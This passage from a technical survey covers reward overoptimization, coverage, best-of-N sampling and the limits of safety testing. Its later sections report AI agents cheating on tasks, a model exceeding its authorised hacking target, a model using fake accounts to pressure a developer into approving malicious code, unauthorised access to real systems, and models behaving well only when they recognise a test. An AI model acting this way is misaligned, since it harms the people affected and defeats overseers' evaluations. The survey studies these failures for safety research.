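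An iterative version of the method has a guarantee under a stronger condition. For every policy, the data must cover well some opponent that is nearly the strongest against it. This is still weaker than requiring coverage of all policies.

### Pessimism from uncertainty about the reward

Another way to be pessimistic is to estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each response. A common method trains several reward models and combines their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the usual combination rules from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random variable $r$ and imagine an adversary who may change its distribution, at a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original. The worst case for the learner is an effective reward of

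$$\tilde r = -\beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is very large, this quantity is the mean of the scores. As $\beta$ goes to zero, it becomes the lowest score. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the common rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

Suppose that eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 0.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact formula gives about −0.84, close to the two low scores. The variance rule gives about −3, lower than any of the ten scores, because the scores are far from normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, where the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. The variance estimate still has a relative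 error of about 71% for five models.

The formula's accuracy depends on the distribution it starts from. If all ten models overrate the same bad response, their scores agree, and the effective reward is as wrong as the mean. Hahami and colleagues therefore require the uncertainty to be calibrated, meaning that the spread of the scores reflects how wrong they are likely to be. Calibration on average over the data would not solve the original problem, because the policy may favour responses on which the scores agree but are wrong. Heavy tails can also make estimates of the exponential average unstable, in which case Hahami and colleagues suggest using a low quantile of the scores instead.

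### Rare exploits that samples miss

Even an exact penalty calculation requires knowing which responses the new policy will favour. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to choose a reward model without training a policy. For the exact RLHF solution, the gain in true reward equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between the true reward and the density ratio of the new policy to the reference. Since this ratio is proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, evaluators can estimate the gain from the reference model's responses if they have a trusted score for each.

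The estimate can be badly wrong when a rare response has a very high learned reward. In the first section's table of five responses, with $\beta = 0.1$, a sample of 1,000 responses will usually miss $y_4$, the rare response with a learned reward of 10. The estimated gain in true reward is then about 0.23, but the optimal policy returns $y_4$ almost every time, and the true reward falls by 0.77.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, describe the same weakness in their method, which predicts the policy that reinforcement learning would produce for a new reward. The method combines policies already trained on other rewards and chooses their weights so that the combined implicit reward matches the new reward on a small set of calibration responses. If the two rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every response, up to a constant for each prompt, the combined policy's KL-penalised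 objective is within $2\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

Calibration measures only an average error. Let $\delta$ be the new reward minus the combined implicit reward. For each prompt, the KL divergence from the predicted policy $\hat\pi$ to the one that optimises the new reward is exactly

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[e^{\delta/\beta}\big] - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\delta]}{\beta}.$$

When all the errors are small compared with $\beta$, this is approximately the variance of $\delta$ divided by $2\beta^2$. Calibration can estimate that variance if the calibration responses resemble those of the predicted policy. But Hamidieh and colleagues point out that a rare exploit of the new reward can dominate the exponential average without affecting the calibration score.

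For example, suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that $\delta$ is zero except on one response, where it is 2. If the predicted policy produces this response once in a million samples, the variance formula gives a divergence of 0.0002 nats. The true divergence is 6.2 nats, and the policy that optimises the new reward produces this response more than 99% of the time. A calibration set of 10,000 responses drawn from the predicted policy would miss it 99 times out of 100.

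In experiments by Hamidieh and colleagues, the calibration score was still a useful filter. They predicted the results of training on 50 rewards that they had not used to build the combination. A prediction counted as a failure if it recovered less than half of the gain in reward and was no closer to the trained policy than the reference model was. Of the 23 predictions with good calibration scores, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the other 27. The researchers have not tested whether the method predicts rare failures that are missing from the calibration set.

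## Does choosing the best of many sampled answers keep the guarantee?

Best-of-$N$ sampling improves a model's answers without further training. For each prompt, it draws $N$ responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. A small average error in the learned reward is enough for a guarantee when $N$ is moderate, but the guarantee weakens when $N$ is large because the draws start to include rare responses whose learned reward is far too high.

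The chance that a particular response appears among $N$ draws is at most $N$ times its chance of appearing in one. The density ratio between best-of-$N$ and the reference model is therefore at most $N$, and so is the average coverage $C$. If $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the learned reward under the reference model, the average error on the returned response is at most $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$ by Cauchy-Schwarz.

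In the first section's table of five responses, best-of-$N$ never returns $y_5$, because the reference model never produces it, but it can return $y_4$, the rare bad response with a learned reward of 10.

| $N$ | Chance of returning $y_4$ | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.01 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.86 | 0.90 |
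| 10,000 | 63% | 6.69 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10.0 | 0.00005 |

The true reward peaks at around ten samples and then falls, while the learned reward keeps rising.

### No selection rule avoids the coverage factor

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues ask how well any method of this kind could do. For a given prompt, an algorithm may draw as many responses from the reference model as it likes, and it receives each one's probability and learned reward. All that anyone knows about the true reward is that the root-mean-square error is at most $\varepsilon$. They prove that for any algorithm and any $C \ge 16$ that some policy can reach, there are a true reward, a learned reward and a comparison policy with coverage at most $C$ for which

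$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \ge \tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose, for example, that the learned reward is 0.5 for every response. One response has probability 0.01 under the reference model, and its true reward is either 0.51 or 0.49. The learned reward is exact for all other responses. The root-mean-square error is 0.001 in both cases, and sampling cannot distinguish them. If the algorithm returns this response less than half the time, it loses at least 0.005 in the first case to a policy that always returns it. Otherwise, it loses at least 0.005 in the second case to a policy that never returns it. The policy that always returns it has $C = 100$, so the theorem's bound is 0.0025.

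The general proof also uses a constant learned reward. If the algorithm departs far from the reference model, the true reward is set low on the responses the algorithm favours, so the reference model does better. If the algorithm stays close, the true reward is set high on responses favoured by a comparison policy that departs further from the reference model.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* proves a similar lower bound for learning from a fixed dataset. When choosing the best of many sampled answers, the algorithm can draw unlimited responses, but this doesn't help because the missing information is about the true reward. The bound describes the worst case, so a particular reward model can do much better.

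### Choosing $N$

For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues bound the regret of best-of-$N$ by

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt N\,\varepsilon,$$

where $C$ is the average coverage of the comparison policy. The first term accounts for good responses that $N$ draws may miss. The comparison policy may put up to $C/N$ of its probability on responses that it produces more than $N$ times as often as the reference model does. The second term is the reward error from before.

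The two terms are equal when $N = (C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, and the regret is then of order $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. With $C$ close to 1 and an error of 0.001, $N$ is about 100 and the regret is about 0.01, ten times the error. With $C = 100$ and the same error, $N$ is about 2,200 and the regret is about 0.05, although the lower bound would allow a regret of order 0.01 or less. A better analysis cannot close this gap, because Huang and colleagues prove that for every $N$ there is a problem with nearly constant $C$ on which best-of-$N$ has a regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, up to logarithms. This happens because $N$ controls both how widely the method searches and how far its answers can depart from the distribution it samples from.

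Under uniform coverage, best-of-$N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. If no response is more than $C_\infty$ times likelier under the comparison policy than under the policy being sampled, each draw can be accepted as a draw from the comparison policy with probability $1/C_\infty$. The chance that none of the $N$ draws is accepted is at most $e^{-N/C_\infty}$, which replaces $C/N$ in the bound. With $C_\infty = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, about 700 samples reduce this term to 0.001 and give an error term of about 0.026.

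For language models, $C_\infty$ is usually far larger than $C$, but the two can be equal when answers are either right or wrong. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, a policy that draws only from the reference model's correct answers makes each of them ten times more likely, so both coefficients are 10.

### Pessimistic rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues separate the two roles of $N$ by applying a chi-squared penalty while sampling, with no training. For a penalty strength $\beta$, their algorithm works as follows:

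1. Draw $N$ responses and find the threshold $\lambda$ for which the average of $\max(0, \hat r - \lambda)/\beta$ is 1.
2. Draw a fresh batch and go through it in order. Accept a response with probability $(\hat r - \lambda)/(R_{\max} - \lambda)$ if its learned reward is above $\lambda$, and reject it otherwise. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward.
3. Return the first response accepted.

In the example with five responses, $\beta = 0.1$ gives a threshold of about 0.83 when $N$ is large. The algorithm accepts $y_4$ every time it appears and $y_1$ less than 2% of the time. Because $y_1$ appears 6,000 times as often, the algorithm returns $y_4$ only about 0.9% of the time, and the average true reward stays at 0.99 however large $N$ becomes. Best-of-$N$ also reaches 0.99 with 100 samples, but its average true reward falls with more.

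With $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt C$, the regret is of order $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. The method needs on the order of $\sqrt C R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ samples, up to logarithms. For $C = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, this is 10,000, compared with about 2,200 for best-of-$N$. Huang and colleagues prove that any algorithm with this guarantee needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples, so some of this sampling is unavoidable. The best $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a developer usually doesn't know, but even with a poor choice of $\beta$, the regret does not get worse as $N$ grows.

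They tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For each problem they generated about 20,000 responses, then repeatedly drew subsets of up to 8,192. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response, for the smallest and largest of their four reward models.

| Model answering | Smallest reward model, best-of-$N$ | Smallest, pessimistic | Largest reward model, best-of-$N$ | Largest, pessimistic |
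|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-$N$ did worse than a single answer on all four models, and pessimism prevented this. With the largest, best-of-$N$ did slightly better than pessimism on three models and clearly better on Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues checked this reward model's scores on one problem and found that the best correct answer scored higher than every wrong one. Pessimism is then needlessly cautious. The comparison also favours pessimism, since they tuned $\beta$ but fixed $N$ at 8,192 for best-of-$N$. When they tuned $N$ as well, the two methods performed similarly. They attribute this to answers being either right or wrong, a case in which best-of-$N$ is nearly optimal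 in theory.

### Win rate instead of average reward

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that expected reward is often the wrong target. When people only compare responses, nobody observes a numerical reward, and developers often report how often a model's answers beat another model's. Sriraman and Block therefore use comparisons to measure both performance and reward error. Their error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is roughly the probability that the learned and true rewards disagree about which of two reference responses is better. In the five-response example, the two rewards disagree only about pairs that contain $y_4$, so $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is about 0.0002.

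Under these definitions, best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The lower bound for expected reward relied on rare responses with large reward errors, and such responses hardly affect the win rate. Too large an $N$ still causes overoptimization, because the bound contains a term of order $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$.

Sriraman and Block remove this problem by drawing $N$ responses, keeping the top $N/M$ by learned reward, and returning one of these at random. As $N$ grows, this rule approaches a quantilizer with $q = 1/M$, and its guarantee improves. With $M = 10$, it returns $y_4$ about 0.1% of the time in the limit. They also show that the chi-squared method's win-rate regret can exceed this rule's by an arbitrarily large factor.

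These results are consistent with those of Huang and colleagues because the two analyses define success differently. Win rate works well for comparing writing assistants, where the size of a reward has little meaning. It is a poor measure of rare harm because a slightly worse response and a seriously damaging one each count as one loss. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret in expected reward.

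### The coverage profile

All these methods need a reference model that produces good responses often enough to find them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how pre-training on text creates such a model. Let $D(y \mid x)$ be the probability of a response in the training data and $\pi(y \mid x)$ its probability under the trained model. Their coverage profile is

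$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P_{y \sim D}\left[\frac{D(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

the probability that a response from the data is at least $N$ times likelier under the data than under the model. Lower values are better. Unlike a coverage coefficient, the profile does not depend on how large the ratio becomes once it passes $N$.

The same definition applies with any comparison policy in place of the data. If the reward is exact and between 0 and 1, best-of-$N$ with $N = 2M\log(1/\delta)$ samples falls short of that policy by at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \delta$, as long as $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half. A good profile is also necessary in the worst case, because for any model and comparison policy there is a task on which best-of-$N$ falls short by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. This task rewards exactly the responses that the comparison policy produces at least $2N$ times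 as often as the model.

The requirement is stricter when only some of the data's answers to a task are good. For instance, if 10% of the responses in the data are correct, a 1% failure rate in covering the data can become a 10% failure rate on the task.

KL divergence gives a bound on the profile. The divergence from the data to the model is the average of $\log(D/\pi)$ over the data, while the profile is the probability that this logarithm is at least $\log N$. The two satisfy

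$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\pi)}{\log N - 1 + 1/N}.$$

With a KL divergence of 2 nats and $N = 1{,}000$, the bound is $2/5.91 \approx 0.34$, so at least 66% of responses from the data have a ratio below 1,000. Reducing the bound to 5% would require $N$ to be about $6 \times 10^{17}$. The inequality is nearly tight in some cases. For example, if a response has a probability of 0.3 in the data and 0.0003 under the model, and one other response accounts for the rest, the KL divergence is 1.82 nats, the bound is 0.31 and the true value is 0.30.

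The bound is of little use for long texts because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.02 nats per token becomes 20 nats over 1,000 tokens, which puts the bound above 1 unless $N$ exceeds a billion. Developers still get good results from far fewer samples.

### Why next-token training can cover its data

A model can have an infinite KL divergence and still cover its data well. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.001 in the data. The response has a 61% chance of never appearing in 500 training examples, and if it never appears, the best-fitting model gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.001 for every $N$ above about 1, because the response is so rare.

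Chen and colleagues prove a general version for the model that makes the training data most likely. Up to constants, and assuming that the class contains the true data distribution, its coverage profile is at most

$$\frac{\text{fine complexity}}{n\log N} + \frac{\text{coarse complexity}}{n}$$

after $n$ examples. Each complexity is the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate the whole class. For the fine one the approximation has to be close, while the coarse one ignores differences in log-probability up to a small multiple of $\log N$. The length of the text does not appear explicitly.

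The proof relies on the logarithmic loss. If a model gives a training example $1/N$ of its true probability, its loss on that example is $\log N$ higher than the true distribution's. The best-fitting model must offset this with lower loss on other examples, and the complexity of the class limits how much it can gain there by overfitting. The model therefore cannot underestimate the probability of many examples this badly, and the number it can underestimate falls as $N$ grows. The Hellinger bound behind Foster and colleagues' result for behaviour cloning also implies good coverage, but does not improve with $N$ in this way.

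The theorem applies to the exact best fit. Chen and colleagues show that one pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent can produce a coverage profile that grows with text length, even for a simple linear model. Normalising the gradients removes this dependence in their analysis.

One experiment tested the theory by training small transformers to find paths through layered graphs. 94% of the graphs had a single valid path. Another 5% required a choice at half of the layers, following a rule too complicated for the model to learn, and the last 1% had 16 equally likely answers. As the number of layers rose from 8 to 24, the final KL divergence grew in proportion, but the coverage profile stayed about the same. A model that guesses at every choice in the 5% group adds about 0.14 nats to the divergence with 8 layers and 0.42 with 24, but the group can add at most 0.05 to the profile at any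 number of layers.

In another experiment, lower KL divergence went with worse coverage. The correct path followed one rule on 90% of graphs and the opposite rule on 10%, and the model could not tell which kind it had been given. Consider a model that follows each rule half the time and one that follows the common rule 90% of the time:

| | Each rule half the time | Common rule 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
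| KL divergence (nats) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Coverage profile at $N = 5$ | 0 | 0.1 |
| Finds the correct path within 10 attempts | 99.9% | 96.5% |

Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in training. The KL divergence kept falling, while the coverage profile improved and then got worse. The coverage profile predicted success better than the KL divergence did when the number of attempts was large, and about equally well when it was small. They could compute the coverage profile because they had designed the data distribution. For ordinary text, they propose choosing between saved versions of a model by comparing the probabilities each assigns to held-out data. In the graph task, this method picked a better version than choosing the one with the lowest KL divergence did.

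### Reinforcement learning can lose coverage

A base model with good coverage may lose it during further training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO, with an exact reward and exact gradients. It measures coverage by the average of $1/\pi(\text{best responses} \mid x)$, which is the expected number of draws needed to find a best response. In one problem it constructs, the base model needs at most six draws on average, but during training this number grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the target regret, even though the average reward rises throughout. The best response becomes so rare that it hardly affects the gradient, and recovery takes exponentially many steps.

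Even a single gradient step can raise the average reward while lowering the probability of the best response. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.17, a good one has reward 0.9 and probability 0.75, and a bad one has reward 0. A small step then slightly lowers the probability of the best response, because the good one is much more common and gains more from the update.

A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty must be weak to allow a small final regret, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after coverage has become exponentially bad. Huang and colleagues instead reset the penalty's reference to the latest policy at regular intervals. Each stage can then use a strong penalty while still letting the policy move far from the base model over many stages. For policies that are linear in fixed features, they prove that the base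 model's coverage governs how many samples and steps several algorithms of this kind need.

Experiments in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) suggest that initial coverage matters. When training rewarded only the complete target behaviour, models that lacked coverage of it at the start, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B base model, failed to learn it.

The argument for resets assumes that the reward is correct. If a learned reward is accurate only on average under the original reference model, each reset lets the policy move further from the responses on which the average error was small. If each stage can at most double a response's probability, ten stages can make it up to 1,024 times as likely.

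## What can these theorems support when a system is deployed?

The coverage coefficients in the previous sections compare a trained policy with the policy that produced its data. When a system is deployed, its inputs also change. Users write their own prompts, and a robot works in places where nobody recorded a demonstration. A small average error then supports only some claims about the system.

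| Claim | Condition it needs |
|---|---|
| The system rarely fails on inputs like those in the tests | A small average error on a random sample of such inputs |
| The system rarely fails in a use that differs from the tests by a limited amount | A small average error and a limit on the shift |
| The system never fails seriously on any input | A uniform error bound, or a barrier that makes the failure impossible |

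### What 30,000 clean tests show

Suppose an evaluator draws 30,000 inputs independently from $D$ and the system handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is $p$, it passes all the tests with probability $(1-p)^{30{,}000}$, which drops below 5% when $p$ exceeds about $3/30{,}000$. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 in 10,000. A system that answers 10 million requests a day could meet this bound and fail 1,000 times a day.

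The change-of-measure inequalities extend the bound to other uses. Set the error to 1 on inputs where the system fails and 0 elsewhere, so that the average error is the failure rate. If no input is more than 50 times likelier in deployment than in the tests, the failure rate in deployment is at most $50/10{,}000$, or 1 in 200. Other limits on the shift give weaker bounds:

| Limit on the shift from tests to deployment | Upper bound on the failure rate |
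|---|---|
| No shift | 0.01% |
| Largest density ratio of 50 | 0.5% |
| Average coverage coefficient of 50 | 7% |
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 16% |
| No limit | 100% |

To keep the bound at 1 in 10,000 despite a fifty-fold shift, the evaluator would need 1.5 million clean tests.

A failure that occurs on one in a million inputs would have only about a 3% chance of appearing in the 30,000 tests. At 10 million requests a day, it would happen about ten times a day. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests with no failures, and no number of random tests from $D$ can rule out a failure on inputs that $D$ never produces.

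The tests also have to be independent. If the 30,000 inputs are the steps of 300 driving episodes, an early mistake can affect the later steps of its episode, so the evaluator has only 300 independent tests and a bound of 1%. Repeating a few test scenarios many times has a similar drawback. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test reports the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, but a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would get the same score.

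*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and that Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. More repeats would make the score more precise for the same scenarios, but would provide little information about new ones. Even if a model never cheated in 25 scenarios drawn at random from a larger collection, it might still cheat in up to about 11% of the collection. Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios themselves, so the scenarios are not a random sample of what users ask for. The ranking is still informative, because chance can't explain the gap between a score of 0.8% and the 62.8% that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored.

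A failure rate also depends on the tasks, the wording of the instructions, and how carefully someone checks the results. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every attempt. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from a similar benchmark. The first figure is a share of successful attempts and the second is a share of logs, but this alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. The strictest warning against cheating cut the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, yet four models cheated more after a warning.

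A failure rate of zero is meaningful only if the sample size is known. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. OpenAI offers this result as one reason to delegate tasks to GPT-6 Astra with more confidence. Zero failures in 100 independent cases would give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, and zero in 10,000 would give 0.03%. Either result would be convincing evidence of an improvement on this kind of task, but it would not show how the model behaves when a user asks it to tidy up a shared database.

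### The theorems keep the prompts fixed

Most theorems about preference learning assume that the prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in training. Chen and colleagues, for instance, use a single distribution of prompts for the training data, the coverage profile and the task on which they measure success. If the prompts change as well, the density ratio for a prompt with its response has two factors:

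$$\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{data}}(x)} \times \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If deployment makes a prompt five times as likely and the new policy makes a response to it ten times as likely, the prompt and response together become 50 times as likely. A KL or chi-squared penalty limits only the factor of ten. The factor of five depends on who uses the system and what they use it for.

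Suppose questions about drug doses make up 0.1% of the training prompts, and the policy has a regret of 1 on them and 0 on everything else. Its average regret is 0.001. If a hospital uses the system and 20% of its questions are about doses, the average regret becomes 0.2, although the policy hasn't changed. In a conversation, the policy also influences later prompts, because people reply to what it writes. A one-step theorem then no longer applies, and errors can accumulate as they do for an imitator.

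Developers can compute only the second factor, because nobody knows the probability that a user will type a given prompt. Chen and colleagues point out that two measures of how well a model covers human-written text, the KL divergence and the coverage profile, also cannot in general be estimated from data, because both depend on the unknown probability of each text under the data distribution. An exception is a model that learns from another model, whose probabilities are available.

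Developers usually measure the average logarithmic loss instead. It is an upper bound on the KL divergence because it also includes the unpredictability of the text itself. If a model has an average loss of 1.5 nats per token on texts of 1,000 tokens, its KL divergence from the data could be anything from 0 to 1,500 nats. The bound on coverage would be useful only if the divergence were no more than a few nats.

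Comparing samples of test prompts and logged user prompts helps a developer find common differences between them. The developer can train a classifier to distinguish the two and convert its output into estimates of the density ratio. But suppose some kind of prompt occurs once in 10 million test prompts and once in 100,000 user prompts. Its density ratio is 100, but a log of 10,000 user prompts has only about a 10% chance of containing an example.

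Some users also search deliberately for inputs on which a system fails. In a competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only about a quarter of the participants ever succeeded. Nearly all of them would have if each had made the average number of attempts, more than 1,200, and every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Many participants probably made only a few attempts, but differences in skill are probably also a reason. If so, the failure rate depends on who is searching.

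The hardest model to break had a failure rate of 0.3% per attempt. If attempts were independent, a person who made 1,000 of them would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit on the density ratio set in advance cannot cover such a person's inputs, because the person keeps changing the input distribution until an attempt succeeds.

### Models that recognise tests

A test may also differ from real use in ways that the evaluator overlooks but the model detects. Suppose that a model recognises a fraction $q$ of its tests and never fails in those, but fails at a rate $f$ whenever it believes that the situation is real. The evaluator then observes a failure rate of

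$$(1-q)\,f,$$

so the true rate can be $1/(1-q)$ times higher than the observed one. If $q = 0.99$, the 30,000 clean tests support a bound of only 1 in 100. If $q = 1$, they support no bound at all.

Evaluators don't know $q$, although some models show signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes the company's safety tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. In the overview, OpenAI reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but performed similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the overview in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

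Mowshowitz argues that similar scores are a sign of decline, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. The formula above supports this under its assumptions. If $q$ rose from 0.5 to 0.75 and the observed failure rate stayed the same, the true rate would have doubled. But recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, and counts of visible signs of recognition miss a model that recognises a test without writing about it.

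A dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and with the usual cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

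Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being evaluated. More tests of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because both explanations predict good behaviour in tests. Only the improved-training explanation predicts that the model will also behave well when it believes nobody is testing it.

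A test can also overstate the failure rate, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid if it knew that it was acting on real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

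Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or greater severity. Dividing four by 481 million would give a reassuring but meaningless failure rate, because the first stage of the scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, and nobody knows how many of those gave a model a comparable opportunity to fail. The incidents also show the weakness of claiming that a failure is impossible because the system has no internet access. Blocking access prevents the failure on every input, however unusual, but only while the block is in place.

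### A risk report and its review

Developers' safety arguments already separate failures that a sample would reveal from failures that it could miss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model has harmful aims or habits its developers did not intend. It argues that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely to be pervasive, and argues separately that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low.

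Average error is good evidence about pervasive misalignment. A model that misbehaves in 1% of ordinary situations would almost certainly do so at least once in 1,000 random tests, unless it recognised that it was being tested. Misalignment that appears only in a rare context corresponds to $y_4$ in the first section's table, or even $y_5$. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

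The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, as a best guess, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but redacted nothing.

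An argument that a system's capabilities are limited can replace uniform accuracy, because it bounds the harm the worst failure can do, however often failures occur. It applies to every input, including ones no evaluator thought of. But it must be made again for each more capable model, and it gets weaker each time.

Developers can also bring their tests closer to real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. Real tasks should be harder for the model to recognise as tests than invented ones. The forecast is still an average over tasks from OpenAI's own staff, and customers may use the agent differently.

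### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A system might avoid the need for uniform accuracy by declining to answer when an input is too unfamiliar. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a guarantee of this kind that requires no limit on the density ratio. The learner receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which an adversary may have chosen. It works as follows:

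1. Fit a classifier $h$ to the training examples.
2. Search the class for another classifier that almost always agrees with $h$ on the training inputs but disagrees with it on as many of the test inputs as possible.
3. Abstain on the test inputs where the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a small fraction of the batch.

If the class contains the true classifier, it is one of the candidates in step 2. So when the search stops, $h$ can be wrong on only a small fraction of the inputs the method still accepts. The method also rarely abstains on inputs like the training data, because every classifier it uses to decide when to abstain agrees with $h$ on nearly all of them.

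With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, both the fraction of wrong answers and the rate of abstention on familiar inputs are of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithms, where $d$ measures the complexity of the class. With $d = 10$ and a million examples, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.3%.

This is still an average over the batch. Suppose that inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and that every input is safe except those in one unknown interval, which may be empty. The learner has 10,000 random training inputs, all of them safe, so $h$ classifies everything as safe. If an adversary places 3,000 of 10,000 test inputs in the gap between two neighbouring training inputs, an unsafe interval containing all 3,000 would fit the training data, so the method abstains on them. If the adversary places only one input there, a classifier with an unsafe interval in that gap would disagree with $h$ on at most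 one of the 10,000 test inputs, so the method accepts the input and may be wrong about it.

A stricter learner could abstain whenever any two classifiers that fit the data disagree, much like Cohen and colleagues' imitator, which queries the demonstrator when plausible models disagree. The stricter learner would never give a wrong answer if the class contained the true classifier. But in this example it would abstain on every number it had not seen, since a short enough unsafe interval could contain any of them.

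The method would also be difficult to use with a language model. The search in step 2 would have to run over all neural networks of a given kind, and a chatbot can't wait for a complete batch of prompts before answering the first. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a guarantee for later inputs, but only if those inputs come from the same distribution as the batch.

### Testing whether the guarantee still applies

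Another option is to decide once, for the whole of a new distribution, whether to trust the classifier. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) develops this idea. The learner sees labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, then either returns a classifier or refuses. Any classifier it returns must have low error on the new distribution. If the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner must, with high probability, return a classifier, so it can't succeed by always refusing.

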